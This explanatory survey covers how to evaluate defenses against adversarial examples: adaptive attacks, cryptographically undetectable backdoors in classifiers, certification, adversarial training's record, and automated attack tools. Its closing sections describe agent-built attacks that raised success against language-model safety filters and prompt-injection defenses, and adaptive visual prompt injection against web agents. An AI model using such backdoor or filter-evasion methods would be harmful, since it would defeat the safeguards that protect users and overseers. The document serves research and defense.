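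Researchers have usually counted a defense as broken only once someone produced adversarial examples against it, which left critics with the harder job. Zimmermann and colleagues want researchers to assume by default that a defense is not robust. Under that assumption, a serious flaw in the evaluation removes the reason to believe the defense is robust, even if nobody has a working attack.

If the evaluation of a defense is flawed, the claim that the defense is robust stays open, just as a theorem can be true even if its first proof is wrong. But an evaluation with no identifiable error doesn't settle the claim the way a correct proof settles a theorem, because it can still have missed an adversarial example.

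### A weak defense for every attack

Tramèr and colleagues propose an informal "no-free-lunch theorem" that for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. They do not prove it, but the defenses described earlier make it plausible. For example, rounding the class scores stops an attack that follows gradients, and adding noise to the scores hinders an attack that sends queries.

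No fixed set of attacks can certify a defense, however large the set is. Running every attack in the set and keeping the best result is itself an attack, so the claim applies to the whole set. Tramèr and colleagues recommend treating earlier attacks, including adaptive attacks that broke earlier defenses, as a sanity check and moving the results of non-adaptive attacks to an appendix.

The claim is about a defender who has seen the attack and designs around it, and it does not imply that every defense can be broken. An attacker who then studies the new defense may defeat it easily, for example by deleting the rounding step from a private copy.

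### Backdoors that no efficient attack can find

Cryptography gives a stronger result, in which even an attacker who studies the finished model fails. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The paper shows that a dishonest company can plant a backdoor that lets it change the decision on any application by slightly altering the application. Without the company's secret key, no efficient algorithm can find an input that triggers the backdoor. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

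Their most general construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces a signature for any message, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Forging a signature without the secret key is infeasible. The dishonest trainer treats one part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature, and adds a component to the classifier that checks whether the signature is valid for the message. If it is, the component overrides the classifier's label.

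Suppose the signature is 512 bits long and the truck image consists of 3,072 numbers. The component reads the signature from the lowest bits of 512 of them. Someone with the secret key can sign any image by changing each of those 512 numbers by at most one level, well within a budget of 8. Ordinary images almost never carry a valid signature, so clean accuracy stays the same. PGD, random search and every other efficient attack do exactly as well as they did on the original classifier. If they left the original with 47% accuracy, they leave the backdoored version with 47% too, although its true robust accuracy is zero.

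This construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptography relies on the same assumption. But Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the component that checks signatures, so an evaluator who reads the code could recognize it and conclude that the model is vulnerable without being able to produce an adversarial example.

They also built a backdoor that stays hidden from an examiner who has all the weights and the training data. It works in a network with one hidden layer of cosine units, whose random weights $g_i$ stay fixed while training sets only the output weights $w_i$:

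$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right)$$

The dishonest trainer draws the $g_i$ so that, for a secret vector $v$, every product $\langle g_i,v\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $v$ to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the classifier's decision. Distinguishing these weights from honest random ones is at least as hard as certain lattice problems, which also underlie much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. A similar construction for the more common ReLU networks depends on sparse principal component analysis being hard.

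Suppose a training method always produces a perfectly robust classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that if someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in such a classifier, no efficient examiner can tell the robust version from a backdoored one that has an adversarial example near every input.

This result's white-box proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer and random features. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proofs do not carry over to pre-trained models, whose weights follow no known distribution. That paper and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) are attempts to extend the idea to modern image classifiers under different assumptions.

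Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key to the lattice-based backdoor can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the backdoor provides. The same must be true of the honestly trained network, or the attack could be used to tell the two apart. So this construction hides its backdoor, but a good attacker would not find the backdoored network robust. Their own backdoor works in some deep networks and stays hidden even from an examiner with unlimited computing power. However, its adversarial examples are very different inputs that get nearly the same output, which is the opposite of the usual kind.

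The trainer must also control more than the training labels. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor installed only through labels cannot be this hard to reconstruct. A defender with as many labeled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can run the attacker's training procedure and learn the same rule.

These results show that even the best possible attack could fail on a model with no true robustness. They give no reason to suspect such a backdoor in an honestly trained defense. When an attack on an ordinary defense fails, the much more likely explanation is that the attack was weak.

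### How much a failure counts

A failed attack is still evidence of robustness if the attack would probably have found a flaw that was there. Let $p$ be the probability that a defense is robust before anyone attacks it, and $d$ the detection rate, the probability that the attack succeeds if the defense is flawed. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{robust}\mid\text{attack failed})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-d)}$$

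Suppose that 100 of 1,000 defenses are robust, so $p$ is 10%. These numbers are invented.

| Detection rate | Flawed defenses missed | All survivors | Survivors that are robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 60% | 360 | 460 | 22% |
| 95% | 45 | 145 | 69% |

When an attack finds 60% of flaws, most of the defenses that survive it are still flawed. Even at 95%, nearly a third of the survivors are. The top row describes a worthless test, such as PGD against defenses whose gradients all round to zero. When that test fails to break a defense, the probability that the defense is sound stays at 10%, so learning that an evaluation was flawed removes support for the defense but isn't evidence against it.

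Repeated attacks provide more evidence of robustness if they fail for different reasons. A second attack that independently finds 60% of the remaining flaws would raise the share of surviving defenses that are robust from 22% to 41%. If the second attack closely resembles the first and finds only 20% of the remaining flaws, the share would rise to 26%.

Nobody knows how often attacks in real evaluations find a vulnerability that exists. Published papers are a poor guide, because inventors who break their own defense usually have nothing to publish. The binarization test can give a rough estimate for a particular attack by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it.

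Tramèr and colleagues had to judge their own detection rate when they attacked the defense that trains a separate detector for each class. Their best attacks left 11% robust accuracy in one version and 37% in the other. They thought a much larger drop unlikely, for four reasons:

- The defense was simple, and nothing in it suggested gradient masking.
- The attack was simple too, which left less room for bugs or for spending the budget on unnecessary goals.
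- Using 200 steps and ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.
- When an attack raised a detector's score without any limit on the change, the resulting images looked like the detector's class, as they do for other robust models.

The extra steps and restarts are good evidence that the search had converged, but only for the objective it used. The recognizable images are weaker evidence, since "Ensemble everything everywhere" also produced them and later fell to 11.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues had also cited the defense's simplicity and recognizable images before their attack, when they expected it to hold. They ended by inviting readers to reduce the accuracy further, especially the 37%.

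### Whether the standard is fair

Inventors of defenses might reasonably complain that a standard no defense can finally pass is unfair, or even unscientific. It is not obvious what "scientific" should mean here, and Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* found little clarity or consensus on the word among security researchers. A common criterion, from the philosopher Karl Popper, is that some possible observation must be able to refute a scientific claim.

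Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, applies this criterion to computer security. One successful break refutes the claim that a measure is enough to keep a system safe, but no observation can refute the claim that every system without the measure is unsafe. Refuting that claim would require a system that lacks the measure and is known to be safe, and a system with no known break may not have been broken yet. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which neither proves the password safe nor refutes the advice against such passwords.

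A precise robustness claim is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because one successful attack within the threat model can refute it. Popper expected people to try to refute any theory, and asking inventors to attack their own defenses applies the same standard. A defense that survives has provisional support, as other tested empirical claims do.

The complaint is justified against critics who predict that someone will eventually break a defense without saying when, because that prediction is as hard to refute as the claims Herley objects to. A critic should therefore present an attack or identify a specific flaw in the evaluation. Herley also warns that required measures tend to pile up, because a new attack can justify adding one but nothing can justify removing one. An evaluation checklist could grow the same way, though Carlini and colleagues partly avoided this by stating that the items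 on theirs are not necessary.

A long record of failed attempts to refute a claim can make it quite credible. *The HACMS program* describes an example from software. By 2011, John Regehr's program Csmith, which tests compilers with random inputs, had found 325 bugs in various C compilers. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, but only in its unproved front end and its model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, Csmith had found in CompCert none of the middle-stage bugs it had found in every other compiler. This failure is strong evidence for CompCert because the same tool had succeeded against all the others. Adversarial training is more credible for the same reason, since attacks that had broken many other defenses failed against it.

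In *Guarantees in Security*, Böhme (2024) recommends using each successful attack to repair both the system and the method that missed the flaw, and then looking for the next flaw. On this view, no evaluation is final, and security claims improve through counterexamples, much as scientific theories do.

### What a certified defense adds

Unlike the security claims that Herley discusses, claims about classifiers can sometimes be proved, because the threat model defines exactly which inputs are allowed. Such a proof rules out every allowed attack on a given image. A defense that provides these proofs is called certified.

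One approach limits how quickly a network's output can change. Suppose the design guarantees that the score lead of "truck" over any other label shrinks by at most 0.25 for each level of $\ell_\infty$ change. If the lead on the truck image is 3, an attacker needs at least 12 levels to erase it, so no attack with a budget of 8 can succeed. In general, with $K$ as the guaranteed limit, the prediction is safe whenever

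$$\frac{z(x)_y-\max_{i\ne y}z(x)_i}{K}>\epsilon$$

The proof does not depend on how well anyone searches, and it also rules out a hidden backdoor within the budget. This limits the conclusion of Goldwasser and colleagues. If networks from some training method normally pass an efficient and correct certification check, nobody can plant an undetectable backdoor within that budget, because the backdoored networks would fail the check.

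Goldwasser and colleagues propose a remedy that works no matter who trained the network. It averages the network's outputs over random points around each input, so that nearby inputs get nearly the same output. The user must choose the size of that region in advance, and a larger region makes the predictions less accurate. A dishonest trainer who knows the size can plant a backdoor that needs a larger change to the input.

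A certificate covers only the stated distance and budget, so it gives no protection against an attacker who rotates the image. Carlini and colleagues add that proofs usually apply only to a specific set of examples. An owner may be able to certify each new image as it arrives, but the certificate shows only that the label is stable, and a stable label can still be wrong.

Certified defenses have also scored lower on robustness than the best uncertified ones. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues wrote that the best uncertified defenses often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude better, and that proving anything about a network not designed for certification was often infeasible, even for networks of modest size. In 2022 Zimmermann and colleagues still found certified defenses behind adversarial training. These comparisons may exaggerate the gap, because certification gives a lower bound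 on robustness while attacks give an upper bound.

Finally, a proof applies to a mathematical model of a system, and the real system may differ from that model. Böhme's example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and a 200,000-line proof that it keeps secrets confidential. The Spectre attack got around that guarantee by measuring small differences in execution time, which the proof did not cover. A classifier's certificate could similarly fail if the proof assumes exact arithmetic and the computer rounds.

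## Why adversarial training has held up

Adversarial training is the main exception to the record of broken defenses. The standard version, which Mądry and colleagues proposed in 2017, trains a network on adversarial examples generated against its current weights. Years of public attacks have lowered the robust accuracy of the original networks by only a few percentage points, though on CIFAR-10 that accuracy was below 50% from the start.

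### Training against the current attack

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker can cause within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. The attacker chooses the change $\delta$ after the defender has fixed the weights. For CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8 levels, one training step works as follows.

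1. Take a batch of training images, one of which is a truck.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget, then run seven PGD steps of 2 levels against the network as it is now.
3. Keep the correct labels, so the altered truck still has the label "truck".
4. Compute how the loss on the altered images depends on the weights, and adjust the weights slightly to lower it.
5. Discard the altered images and repeat with the next batch and the new weights.

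Step 4 treats the altered image as fixed, even though new weights may make a different alteration the worst one. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut. If $\delta^*$ is the worst change for the current weights, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)$$

The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. The loss of a real network is not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments. In these, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

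How well the method works depends on how good the attack in step 2 is. Suppose one allowed change to the truck gives a loss of 2 and another gives a loss of 5. If the attack finds only the first change, training will lower the loss of 2 but may leave the loss of 5 unchanged.

Adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because each weight update requires seven extra gradient computations. It also needs a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same digit for every image, although ordinary training could have made them accurate.

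### Three explanations

Adversarial training may have held up because the attack changes whenever the network's weights do, so the training examples target its current weaknesses. Other researchers had trained networks on adversarial examples made against similar networks, but Mądry and colleagues report that white-box PGD reliably fools the resulting networks. A network can learn to resist examples made for another network and still have weaknesses of its own.

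An adversarially trained network is an ordinary classifier, with no rounding, added noise or detector to disrupt gradients. The whole defense is in its weights, so an evaluator who has them can use a standard attack with little adaptation. Athalye and colleagues concluded that adversarial training does not obfuscate gradients. Their attacks fooled the network on some images, but the results were consistent with its published accuracy. The original evaluation had already tested for all five of their warning signs.

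The third explanation is that adversarial training makes the loss vary more regularly around each image, so simple attacks come close to the worst case. In Mądry and colleagues' restart experiments, the loss on adversarially trained networks leveled off quickly, at much lower values than on ordinary networks. The final images were about as far apart as random points within the budget, yet their losses were similar. An attacker therefore seems to gain little by searching further, though Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that a few isolated images with much higher loss could exist.

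Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain why regularity helps an attacker. They proved that if the class scores are linear functions of the image, a multi-targeted attack, which targets each wrong label in turn, always finds the worst image within the budget. Ordinary PGD has no such guarantee. On a million random linear classifiers with three classes, PGD with two restarts found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. Real networks are not linear, but Gowal and colleagues expect the multi-targeted attack to do well on networks that are nearly linear within the budget.

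### The attack record

Mądry's group invited the public to attack an adversarially trained MNIST network. The *mnist challenge* (2017) let attackers change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The group published the network's weights in October 2017 and accepted new attacks until May 2022.

| Attack | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52% |
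| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 88.79% |
| MultiTargeted | August 2019 | 88.36% |
| Square (gradient-free) | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

Adding restarts to PGD lowered accuracy by almost 3 points on the first day, and nearly four years of new attacks lowered it by another 1.62 points. Gowal and colleagues lowered accuracy to 88.21% with well-tuned ordinary PGD, which is 0.21 points above the lowest accuracy on record.

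The group's public CIFAR-10 network had a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%, which Gowal and colleagues reduced to 44.03% with their multi-targeted attack. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and measured 44.04% on the same network. The results were just as close on a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with separate loss terms for clean and altered images. Gowal and colleagues measured 53.07%, and Croce and Hein measured 53.08%.

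Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because AutoAttack includes a version of PGD that targets wrong labels one at a time. But it also runs Square, which uses no gradients, and FAB, which searches for the smallest successful change. On the Mądry network, the targeted PGD alone left 44.28% accuracy, and the other attacks lowered it by only another quarter of a percentage point.

Croce and Hein's other results show how unusual this stability was. They tested 25 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, and sixteen came within 6 points of their published accuracies. The other nine lost between 11 and 40 points, including one that fell from 31.4% to zero. The most robust networks all used some form of adversarial training, and the best kept 59.53% accuracy.

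Researchers have since raised that figure with larger networks and more training data. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* listed a network by Bartoldson and colleagues as first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The network's robust accuracy at 8/255 is about 74%. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that adversarial training was difficult on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists an ImageNet network with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy.

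### How close attacks come to the worst case

Two attacks can agree and still miss the same adversarial examples, but a proof of robustness can put an upper limit on how many they missed. Croce and Hein tested one MNIST network whose developers had proved that it would classify at least 93.32% of test images correctly under any perturbation of up to 0.3. AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified, so it missed adversarial examples for at most 64 of the 10,000 images.

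Weaker attacks missed more adversarial examples on this network. Its published accuracy under attack was 96.38%. The best gradient attack in AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 94.88%, and Square reduced it to 93.97%, so the published figure was at least 2.4 points too high. The developers had trained the network to make proofs of robustness possible, so the gap could be larger for networks trained only against PGD.

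Square also did at least as well as every gradient attack in AutoAttack on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, including Mądry's. By Athalye and colleagues' criteria, this is a sign of gradient masking. The masking seems mild on Mądry's MNIST network, since Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD slightly outperformed Square there. On his CIFAR-10 network, targeted PGD was stronger than Square, as expected, reducing accuracy to 44.28% compared with 53.10%.

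Ordinary PGD can still overestimate robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by several percentage points. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that its strongest adversarially trained network had 61.10% accuracy under PGD but 56.30% under the multi-targeted attack, which targets each wrong label in turn. AutoAttack, which is more varied, later lowered the accuracy only slightly further, to 56.03%.

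### When the training attack is too weak

Because adversarial training takes a lot of computation, researchers tried replacing the seven PGD steps with a single FGSM step. Mądry and colleagues found that at large perturbation budgets, the resulting networks had no robustness to PGD and did poorly on unaltered images.

FGSM produces only one altered version of each image, by taking a single step based on the gradient at the starting point. A network trained on these images can lower its loss by becoming accurate on just those images, or by changing its gradients so that the step produces a harmless image. Athalye and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks learned gradients that pointed the wrong way. Such a network looks robust under FGSM, but an attack with more steps still finds adversarial examples. The problem is milder when the allowed perturbation is small, because the loss is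 often nearly linear over short distances, so one step finds roughly what PGD would.

Single-step training uses an ordinary network and rebuilds its attack for the current weights, so those two features alone can't explain why adversarial training has held up. The training attack also has to find an image close to the worst case.

Cascade adversarial training was the other defense whose claims survived Athalye and colleagues' 2018 study. It trains a network on stored examples from iterative attacks on a first network, plus examples from single-step attacks on the network being trained. Attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.015, half the usual size, reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 15%.

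*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) creates each training example with one step toward the most confusing wrong label and also alters the training labels. The paper describes its training as about ten times faster than TRADES. Croce and Hein reduced the robust accuracy of its two networks from the published 58.6% and 66.9% to 29.35% and 26.93%. On the second network, AutoPGD with the usual cross-entropy loss left 69.62%, which alone would have confirmed the original claim, but the version that targeted each wrong label left 29.73%.

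Single-step adversarial training can work if researchers choose the step carefully. Wong and colleagues' 2020 method starts the step from a random point, and their network kept 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 44.04% of Mądry's network. Multi-step training isn't completely safe either. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes research showing that TRADES can mask gradients with some choices of batch size, learning rate and loss weighting.

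Adding another defense can weaken the training attack in the same way, as with k-Winners-Take-All and ME-Net. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that ME-Net's training attack was too weak to find the worst images. Under their attacks, k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training kept only 0.16% accuracy, and ME-Net with adversarial training kept 32%. A network of the same design with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%.

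These failures are good evidence for the second explanation, that adversarial training holds up partly because it uses an ordinary network with no added components. The person training such a network can attack it about as well as an outsider can. A component that confuses attackers also keeps the defender from finding the strong adversarial examples needed for training.

### Other kinds of change

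Adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of perturbations used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks did at least as well at budgets smaller than the training budget, but the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just above that budget. Athalye and colleagues noted that training only on $\ell_\infty$ examples gives limited robustness under other distance metrics.

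Mądry and colleagues were more optimistic about their MNIST network, which kept good accuracy under PGD with $\ell_2$ changes as large as 4.5. But they also wrote that changes this large could confuse people. If a network still looks robust at that distance, PGD may have failed to find adversarial examples that exist, especially since gradient attacks tended to work poorly on MNIST networks.

Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing. In Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, worst-case robustness across several kinds of change was 23.5 points below the average.

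### Could it be luck?

Researchers have proposed hundreds of defenses, so one might have survived by chance. If 300 worthless defenses each had an independent 1% chance of escaping every attack, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one survived. People would then study the survivor and find reasons for its success.

This objection is weakened by the fact that different teams have trained many networks this way, with different designs and data, and a lucky accident in one network should not recur in the others. Attackers also had more reason to study this defense than most, since Mądry's group published its networks and ranked the attacks on them. Finally, attacks already fool Mądry's CIFAR-10 network on more than half of the test images, and stronger attacks add only a few more. A defense that survived because nobody could search it properly would be more likely to collapse once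 someone found a better search.

The networks are not fully independent, however. They all learned from gradient attacks, so they could share a weakness that such attacks miss. Results on CIFAR-10 from Square, a gradient-free attack, make a large weakness of this kind less likely, but gradient-free attacks can miss things too. The record also depends on what counts as adversarial training. If *Bilateral Adversarial Training* is included, there have been serious failures. The record supports multi-step training against a strong attack on an otherwise ordinary network, but not every method published as adversarial training.

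### What surviving means

Mądry and colleagues claimed about 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack and called this "still far from satisfactory". The claim has held up partly because it was modest. Their network was not robust on most images, and later attacks found roughly the same failure rate.

Even at 74% robust accuracy, an attacker succeeds on about one image in four. If the attacker can choose among ten images and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 95%. The network is a much better defense when the attacker has to alter one particular image.

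Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. The robust CIFAR-10 networks in *VanillaBench* classify 82% to 94% of these images correctly, compared with 99.44% for its ordinary reference network. The gap remains substantial when robust networks are compared with ordinary networks of the same design.

Progress on these benchmarks has not made widely used vision systems robust. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used transfer attacks to make six commercial vision-language models misidentify people or miss sexual content, with success rates from 22% to 100%. They called the robustness of such systems a largely unsolved problem.

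## Whether tailored attacks can be automated

Studying each defense and building an attack for it takes skill and time, so a tool that automated this work would be valuable. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no such tool was possible, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses they studied. That is a good argument against applying the same procedure to every defense. But a program could examine each defense and choose a strategy to suit it, as a person does, and researchers have since built several that try to do this.

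### What a fixed suite misses

AutoAttack is the best-known fixed procedure. It runs four attacks on every model: two versions of AutoPGD with different losses, FAB, and the gradient-free Square. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. AutoAttack needs no tuning, so its results are easy to compare across papers.

The AutoAttack suite is a good remedy for evaluations whose only flaw was weak attacks. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) ran it on 24 defenses in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. Defensive distillation kept 2.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 4/255. At the same budget, k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), whose class scores jump after tiny changes to the image, kept 19.82%. The tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues had reduced k-WTA to 0%, but at 8/255, so the larger budget may explain part of the gap. The adversarially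 trained version of k-WTA was tested at 8/255 with both attacks, and it kept 5.40% under AutoAttack and 0.16% under the tailored attack.

AutoAttack is even less suited to detectors, which five of the thirteen defenses include. Its attacks are optimized only to produce a wrong label, so any image that also evades a detector does so by chance. Three of its four attacks fail against components without a usable gradient, and Yao and colleagues had to add BPDA to AutoAttack for a fair comparison. AutoAttack can also optimize for the wrong goal, as it did with the dummy classes that DAWA was built to get around.

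A fixed attack can rank two defenses in the wrong order. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* compares protections for AI systems that operate a browser. Its fixed attack compromised the system 15.9% of the time with a defense called SnapGuard and 70.4% of the time with one called DeAction. After the attacks were refined separately for each defense, the rates rose to 80.6% with SnapGuard and 74.1% with DeAction.

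### Searching for an attack

Yao and colleagues noticed that most tailored attacks combine the same parts. They collected those parts in a library, with eight attack algorithms, a range of losses (including targeted losses and logit matching), and ways of making a network easier to attack. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, searches the library for a combination that works on a given defense.

1. Try removing each layer that can be removed, and try several BPDA approximations for components that block gradients. Keep the altered copy that helps a standard attack most. The copy only supplies gradients, and the real defense still decides whether an image succeeds.
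2. Try 64 combinations of algorithm, loss and settings on 100 images, using the results so far to choose the next combination.
3. Keep the best quarter, double the number of images and test again, until one attack is left.
4. Set aside the images that this attack fools and search for another attack on the rest. Stop after three attacks.

On ten of the 24 defenses, the search found adversarial examples for more of the images than AutoAttack did, by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points. On the other 14, it did about as well, typically in half the time. The table lists some of the robust accuracies, alongside the best result from a human-designed attack.

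| Defense | Budget | AutoAttack | Search | Designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (a leaderboard network) | 8/255 | 62.80% | 62.79% | – |
| k-WTA | 4/255 | 19.82% | 11.11% | 0% (at 8/255) |
| k-WTA with adversarial training | 8/255 | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 8/255 | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 0.03 | 77.64% | 39.54% | 31.6% |

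The search's most impressive result is in the last row. This defense rejects images on which the network has low confidence, and its inventors had designed a special attack for it. The search reduced accuracy to 26.87% when it was allowed eight attacks in sequence instead of three. That is lower than the inventors' figure, even though the search did not have their method in its library. For the third row, Yao and colleagues removed the algorithm that people had used to break the defense, and the search found a substitute that was nearly as good.

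The tool did less well when its library lacked the idea behind the best attack. People broke the defense in Turning a Weakness into a Strength by searching along the line between the original image and an adversarial one. The tool could not express that search. It instead found a weak form of PGD, which often gets past the detector because the images it produces do not give the classifier unusually high confidence.

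The search can also fail for lack of time. It normally limited each attack to three seconds per image. At 4/255, k-WTA with adversarial training looked strong under this limit, with 63.56% accuracy. Raising the limit to 30 seconds reduced accuracy to 17.70%, but the search took about 26 hours instead of three.

Yao and colleagues accept that their library is incomplete and that people will have to invent new kinds of attack. This limitation is less serious than it sounds, because Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses with techniques that were already known. Much of the expert's work was choosing and combining those techniques, which Yao and colleagues' search automates.

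### GPT-4 and AI-Guardian

A language model can write attack code that no library contains. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, used GPT-4 to write all the code for an attack on AI-Guardian, a defense that had just appeared at a leading security conference. AI-Guardian overwrites some of an image's pixels with a secret pattern. It trains the network to give such images scrambled labels, and unscrambles them afterward. If $f$ is the network, $M$ is 1 for the pixels it keeps and 0 for the rest, $Z$ is the pattern and $P$ is the scrambling, the defended classifier is

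$$g(x)=P^{-1}\big(f(M\cdot x+(1-M)\cdot Z)\big)$$

The threat model gives the attacker the network $f$ and lets them query $g$ for its scores, but keeps $M$, $Z$ and $P$ secret.

Carlini's attack recovers all three secrets. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the attacker queries a blank image and then 784 copies that each have one pixel changed. If changing a pixel leaves the scores the same, the defense must be overwriting that pixel. The attacker can work out the scrambling from $f$ without any queries, because training has made the scrambled label the easiest wrong answer to reach. Finally, the attacker uses gradient descent to find the pattern that reproduces the defended model's scores. With all three secrets, the attacker can attack the whole defense directly, which reduced robust accuracy from a claimed 98% to 8%.

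GPT-4 wrote the code, but Carlini did nearly everything else. He chose a defense he could see was weak, partly because its inventors reported that most attacks failed even with a budget twice the full range of pixel values. He also planned each stage and fixed simple bugs by hand. Some of his early ideas were wrong, such as trying to recover the pattern before the scrambling, and GPT-4 wrote working code for those too. It never asked for clarification when an instruction was unclear, and it repeated mistakes he had already corrected. Carlini was certain he could have written the attack faster himself.

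### Agents working alone

Two years later, Carlini and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether an AI agent could carry out an entire tailored attack. They got the code from 46 papers to run, which gave them 51 implementations of real defenses. They added 24 from a self-study course that had rewritten published defenses to be as short and clear as possible. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images and must return altered images within the perturbation limit. An attack succeeds if it cuts the defense's accuracy to less than half its value on the original images, a looser standard than a complete break.

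The first five rows of the table come from the March 2025 version, and the last two from Carlini and colleagues' conference version that July.

| Attacker | Textbook code (24) | Original code (51) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | – | 6% |
| o3-mini | – | 6% |
| GPT-4o | – | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

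The March version also records where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attacks on original code failed. The agent got 31 of the 51 defenses to run in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, found a useful gradient step for 13 and completed an attack on 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version does not have.

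Other failures came more from not understanding the defense. When gradients existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agents never found a way to fix them, which is often the main part of an adaptive attack. Giving the agents a paper that described a successful attack on the defense did not help much.

These scores are more than a year old, and coding agents have since become far better at working with large, messy programs, so the 37% is best read as a lower bound on what agents can do now.

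### Results from 2026

The newer work mostly targets defenses for language models. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents received 33 published attack algorithms and a scoring program, then wrote, tested and revised their own. Against a large model trained to resist prompt injection, the best of the agents' algorithms succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automated tuning. Against a safety filter, the agents raised the success rate from 48% to 80%.

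The agents achieved these results mainly by recombining and tuning existing methods, and did much worse when they started with only one method. *Claudini* proposes that surviving such agents should be the minimum requirement for any new defense. But the agents developed the algorithm behind the perfect score on unrelated models and never saw the defense, so it was not an adaptive attack in Athalye and colleagues' sense. The attack on the safety filter is a better example of automated tailoring, because the agents worked directly against the filter.

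*PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive". A "defense-adaptive" attacker knows how the defense works, while an "iterative-adaptive" attacker revises the attack after seeing each response. A program that is only iterative-adaptive may never exploit the defense's weak point, however many rounds it runs.

*AutoDojo* (2026) automates adaptive prompt injection against AI agents that use tools. One of the defenses it tests, a classifier called PIGuard, blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the automated ones succeeded. Of the five defenses that had almost entirely stopped the fixed attacks, only Progent remained effective against the automated ones.

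### What an agent's result is worth

Researchers can now afford to have an agent attack their defense before they submit a paper, and reviewers can do the same before they accept it. In the March 2025 tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, a price also available to real attackers.

A successful attack shows that a defense is flawed whether an agent or a person carries it out, but a failed attack by an agent, like any failed attack, doesn't prove that the defense is robust. Suppose 10% of new defenses are robust and an agent breaks 37% of the flawed ones. By the formula given earlier, a defense that survives has a 15% chance of being robust. If the agent breaks 90% of the flawed ones, the chance rises only to 53%. People may also break defenses that programs can't. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario that Nasr and colleagues gave them.

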